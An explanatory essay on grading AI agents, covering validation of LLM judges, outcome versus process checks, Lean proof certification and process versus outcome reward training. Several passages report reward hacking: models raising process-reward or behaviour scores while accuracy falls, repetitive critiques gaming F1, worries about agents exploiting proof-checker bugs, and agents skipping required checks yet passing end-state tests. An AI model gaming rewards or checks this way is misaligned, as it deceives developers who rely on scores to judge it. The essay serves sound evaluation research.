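A tester should check the grader on the agent's own runs, because accuracy on a public benchmark may not carry over. Two people should label a sample independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and record how often they agree before discussing their labels. If they often disagree, the rubric needs work before anyone can say whether the grader is right. They should label separately whether a run contains an error, where the error is and what caused it, since a grader may be good enough at one of these judgments and not the others.

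The sample must include runs that the grader passed, because those contain the faults it missed. When faults are rare, the sample must also be large. If 5% of runs are faulty, a random sample of 300 contains only about 15 faulty ones. A grader that catches 13 of them has an observed detection rate of 87%, but the true rate could be from about 60% to 98%. The tester can find more faults by labelling extra flagged runs, but must then weight the results to match the real mix of flagged and passed runs.

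Deliberately damaging good runs is an easy way to get more test cases. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes nine kinds of damage, including wrong arguments, invented tools, missing steps and useless repetition. The tester then knows the right verdict without human labels, as long as the original run was sound and the damage makes it worse. The tester should run the grader on both versions and report its paired discrimination. If the grader compares two runs, the tester should also swap their order. In a small test on ordinary text, a 7B judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of English pairs.

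Inserted faults can be unusually easy to spot, so evaluators must also test the grader on natural failures and report those results separately. Xu and Gao recommend comparing the grader with predictors that cannot do the task properly, such as one that always blames the last step or one that reads each step alone. If one of these does equally well, the test cannot show that the grader is checking anything. Another of their tests moves a suspected cue but leaves the error where it is, to see whether the grader's accuracy drops.

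The tester then has to choose a threshold based on the share of faulty runs expected in real use, and repeat the validation whenever the judge model, its prompt or the agent's harness changes. Even an update to the software that hosts the judge can matter, as it did in Mohammadi's experiment.

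## When is checking the result enough?

Graders that read trajectories take a lot of work to validate. Checking the result usually takes less work and lets the agent do the task in its own way.

Anthropic advises against testing whether an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. Its engineers found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody foresaw. In one τ²-bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test, although its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

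A result check that accepts only one final database can be as narrow as one that requires a reference trajectory. τ²-bench grades the end state, so in this example it probably rejected an unexpected result rather than an unexpected route. The airline might also prefer an agent that does not exploit loopholes in its policy, so the tester has to decide whose interests count before choosing any metric.

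In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) give similar advice about coding agents. They recommend strict checks, such as whether the agent ran the tests, for simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks, they advise against enforcing a fixed sequence of tools and suggest that an LLM judge assess whether the agent solved the problem safely. They call this check outcome-based, but it may be partly process-level, because a judge can't always tell from the result whether the steps were safe.

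### Why the same guides also look at trajectories

According to Anthropic's guide, coding evaluations typically rely on unit tests and an LLM judge of code quality, and evaluators add other graders only as needed. One sample test in the guide also requires specific steps, which seems to contradict its advice, but Anthropic included them only for illustration, as in its refund example. The agent has to fix a bug that lets people log in with an empty password, and the test requires it to read a file in the login code, use the editing tool and run the tests. An agent that repaired the code with a shell command would fail, even if the login was then secure.

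Anthropic also tells evaluators to read transcripts, mainly to check whether the test is fair. So the score can still depend only on outcomes, while people read a sample of transcripts to decide whether to trust it.

Mullen and Gunderman go further and argue for automatic checks on single actions. A team that sees a benchmark score move by a few points often can't tell why, but small behavioural checks can show what changed. One of their examples asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes it only if it searched the web. An answer key for this question would soon be out of date, while a search call is easy to detect. The check would still pass an agent that searched but ignored the results. Mullen and Gunderman recommend using such checks alongside tests of the whole task, mainly to catch behaviour that gets worse after a change to the prompt or model.

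### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking the result is most clearly enough for a formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check step by step. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of code. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they established:

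- The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

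None of these checks concerns how Alpöge and the AI found the proof. They may have gone through thousands of failed attempts, but that doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

Even when Lean checks a proof, someone has to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it.

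A more practical risk is that the proof is valid but proves a different theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could draw the wrong conclusion. To discover the mismatch, a reader has to compare the paper with the formal statement, and the AI's trajectory would not help with that.

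The checker can also have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who built one of the two formally verified checkers, had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Lean's developers responded with more independent checkers and with checkers proved correct. These address the risk for every proof, whereas reading an agent's trajectory would address it only for the proof that agent wrote.

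### The general condition

A check of the result is enough to judge a run if two things are true:

1. The path has no effects of its own that matter.
2. The check covers everything that matters about the result.

Checking the result is enough when two runs with the same result are equally good, because a grader that sees only the result doesn't need to tell them apart.

Formal proofs come close to meeting both conditions. Xena recommends compiling AI-written code in a sandbox because running it could in principle delete files. The final checks of the Riemann proof used an export that could not run harmful code. Whether the first condition holds also depends on what a person cares about. The cost of the search matters to whoever pays for it, but not to a mathematician who wants to use the theorem. Certification is enough for someone who needs a true theorem, but not for someone who wants to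 understand the ideas behind it.

The kettle shop meets neither condition. Its agent writes to customers while it works, and a wrong statement about the refund policy can mislead a customer even if the payments table ends up correct. A coding agent in a sealed sandbox usually meets the first condition, since nobody outside sees its failed attempts. The second is harder because tests rarely cover every way code can be wrong.

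The condition also covers only the run that the tester graded. A copied proof, like a copied bug fix, may satisfy its user but provides little evidence of the model's ability.

### Widening the check

If a check misses something important, the tester can often extend it without grading the steps the model took. SWE-bench Verified, for example, requires a fix to pass the tests that previously failed without breaking any that passed. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks a shop's database to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation page could appear without one. OSWorld's checks inspect files, application settings and databases after the agent has stopped. Anthropic's sample test of a login fix also checks that the security log records a blocked attempt, which is better evidence that the fix works than a change in the code.

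Checking the end state works only for effects that the environment records. If the kettle shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that returns are free, the database does not change. The shop could save every message and count it as part of the end state, but a judge would then still have to read the conversation.

### Forbidding some actions without prescribing the rest

The tester can also forbid certain actions and leave the rest of the path open. Technically this is a process-level metric, because code has to search the trajectory for the forbidden action, but it restricts the agent much less than a reference trajectory does. If a task takes several different calls, a strict reference accepts only one order, while a rule against paying before checking eligibility accepts half of the possible orders. If only those two calls depend on each other, the rule rejects only the faulty orders.

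A limit on a value, such as the $100 cap in Anthropic's refund test, works in the same way.

Prohibitions need a result check alongside them, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. They also need test cases in which the otherwise prohibited action is right. Anthropic's tests for web search in its Claude.ai chatbot included questions that required a search and others that the model should answer from what it already knew. Using only the first kind might produce an agent that searches for almost everything, and using only the second might produce one that never searches.

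Building the prohibition into the tool is often even better. If the kettle shop's payment tool blocked any payment that hadn't passed the eligibility check, and someone had tested that block, checking the payments table would be enough to confirm that this rule was followed.

Prohibitions, like other coded rules, work only if someone has thought of the harmful action in advance and code can detect it.

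### What changes when the metric is a reward?

Developers also use metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A grader's mistakes matter more there than in an evaluation. A grader that overrates confident writing makes some evaluation scores too high, but using it in training also teaches the model to produce more confident writing, so the error grows.

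In outcome supervision, the developer labels only the final result of each attempt, while in process supervision they label each step. The developer can use either kind of label to train a reward model, which predicts labels for new attempts.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The outcome-based versions learned from their own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-based versions learned to imitate solutions written by people, and some also used a reward model trained on 9,856 human labels of steps. For each test question, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a vote or a reward model picked one. For each version, people then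 checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from correct final answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Learned from correct final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
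| Learned from an outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitated human solutions, then learned from a process reward model | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the third and fourth rows, the versions differ by less than two points on wrong answers, but one gives faulty reasoning for a correct answer nearly three times as often. That would matter to a student who wanted to learn the method. The last column is imprecise because the human checkers often disagreed. Counting only errors that both checkers found would lower the 12.4% to 2.1%, and counting errors that either checker found would raise it to 22.8%.

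The fifth row is surprising because this version had almost no process supervision but still made few reasoning errors. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model's predictions agreed better with human labels of the steps than with the correctness of the final answer. The model had apparently learned to recognise good steps to predict correct answers, though they caution that this may be specific to the data set.

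### 800,000 labelled steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a harder set of problems. At OpenAI, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first error in each. A process reward model trained on these labels chose one of many GPT-4 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices were correct. On 234 questions from recent exams, 72.9% of its choices were correct, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

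Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled experiment. They trained three small reward models on identical solutions with different labels, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. The model trained on a label for each step did best, followed by the one trained on a judgement of the whole solution, and then the one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

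This experiment separates two advantages of checking the steps. The large model's verdict on a whole solution was better than an answer check because the model could reject a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Labels for each step were better still because they also showed where the error was.

Lightman and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Uesato and colleagues mainly because they used far more step labels. In Lightman and colleagues' data, too, a small amount of process supervision gave results similar to those from a large amount of outcome supervision. They did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so 78.2% measures how well the reward model chose among solutions, not how much a model would learn from training with that reward model.

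### Do step labels make learning easier in theory?

Outcome supervision leaves the learner to work out which steps were responsible for the result. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analysed how many more examples this takes. In their set-up, a run has H steps, each with a true reward, and outcome supervision reveals only the total:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

A learner might overrate one step, underrate another and still predict the total correctly. Jia and colleagues prove that such errors stay under control if the training data cover the relevant situations well. When many runs reach the same situation by different routes, a learner that misjudges some of those routes will usually get some totals wrong as well. Their method fits step rewards to the totals and then trains on the fitted rewards. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic term, the error in predicting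 how well a new way of acting will do is at most:

H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

Here n is the number of runs in the data. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and choices, of how often the new way of acting makes a choice in a situation to how often the data contain that choice there. To keep the bound constant, n has to grow in proportion to H³, which is far slower than exponential growth. Runs that are twice as long might need eight times as much data.

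This is less reassuring for language models, because C can be enormous. A language model's situation includes all the text so far, so two different routes almost never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in token-by-token training, their measure essentially requires the data to cover whole runs.

The result also assumes that the data already exist. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that gather their own data by trial and error. Outcome feedback was again efficient under certain coverage conditions. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which a learner that sees only the total reward needs many more attempts than one that sees each step's reward. The gap grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters.

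Smaller gaps can matter in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses chains in which one hidden step is weaker than the others. It concludes that, for a chain of H steps, process supervision reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly H / ln H, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which allows gaps that grow polynomially with the length of the run.

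All this theory assumes that the total is correct. In Jia and colleagues' set-up, skipping the eligibility check would lower the total by the value of that step, but checking the kettle shop's payments table gives run B a full score. The theorem therefore does not show that the shop can safely train its agent on the end state alone.

Calculating step labels from results doesn't solve this problem. A developer can start from a given step, let the model finish the task many times and score the step by how often the model succeeds. An agent that skips the eligibility check on a qualifying order will still complete the refund, so skipping the check gets a good score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where a model may reach the right answer from a wrong step. Such labels can speed up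 learning, but they contain no information about rules that the result check misses.

### Training on step scores in 2026

Developers still want step scores because outcome rewards are often too sparse to learn from. In a common form of training, the model attempts the same problem several times and learns from the differences in reward between the attempts. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses process scores to rank these failed attempts. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that rewarding only the final outcome gives an agent too little information to improve its choice of tools.

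A model trained on process scores can learn to raise those scores without solving more problems. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition mathematics using only the scores of a process reward model. The model's scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. Low accuracy was expected because the problems were very hard for a model of that size, but the scores did not reflect it. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style. One reward model encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and another encouraged solutions so short that they contained almost nothing that could be wrong.

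Simple behavioural rewards can fail in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned points for its answer and also for searching, formatting correctly and giving citations that looked well supported. Its training score held at about 0.50 while its accuracy on questions kept out of training fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Allowing longer responses did not help, and the developers concluded that the reward was at fault, because the agent could earn the behaviour points without answering correctly.

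*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques that matched human ones. With recall as the reward, the model wrote far too many critiques. With F1 instead, which also penalises unmatched critiques, it eventually repeated identical ones, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

Outcome rewards are no safer than step scores if the check has loopholes. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as hard to exploit when the verifier is trustworthy. Lean meets that condition, but many coding tests don't. Many developers therefore use a reliable check to decide whether an attempt succeeded and step scores to provide more detail.

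Outcome labels can also train a better process grader. Fan and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model read a solution, label each step and then judge the result. They used 3,200 labelled solutions and rewarded the model only for its final judgement. Its F1 score for finding the first error in mathematical solutions still rose from 60.3 to 85.2. On agent trajectories, its accuracy at this rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

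Training a grader on results probably does less to teach it to find wrong steps when the steps only loosely determine the result. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a grader has to find the wrong step to judge the answer well. But an agent can make a mistake and recover, or skip a required check without changing the result, so a grader trained on results is less likely to learn to detect these errors.

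### A good reward can be a poor measurement

When nearly every attempt fails, a score for completed subgoals can be a useful reward because it shows which attempt came closest, even if it is a poor measure of whether the agent is ready for use. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent can sensibly measure pass^10, the chance that ten runs all succeed, but this would be a poor reward for an agent that rarely succeeds even once.

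A metric also becomes weaker evidence once a model has trained on it. The search agent's training score looked stable, and only the separate test of its answers showed the decline. Developers therefore need at least one measure that is not used in training. If they reward only results, they should inspect the steps of some successful runs, as Uesato and colleagues did. If they reward steps, they should check results on new tasks with a grader the model has not trained against.
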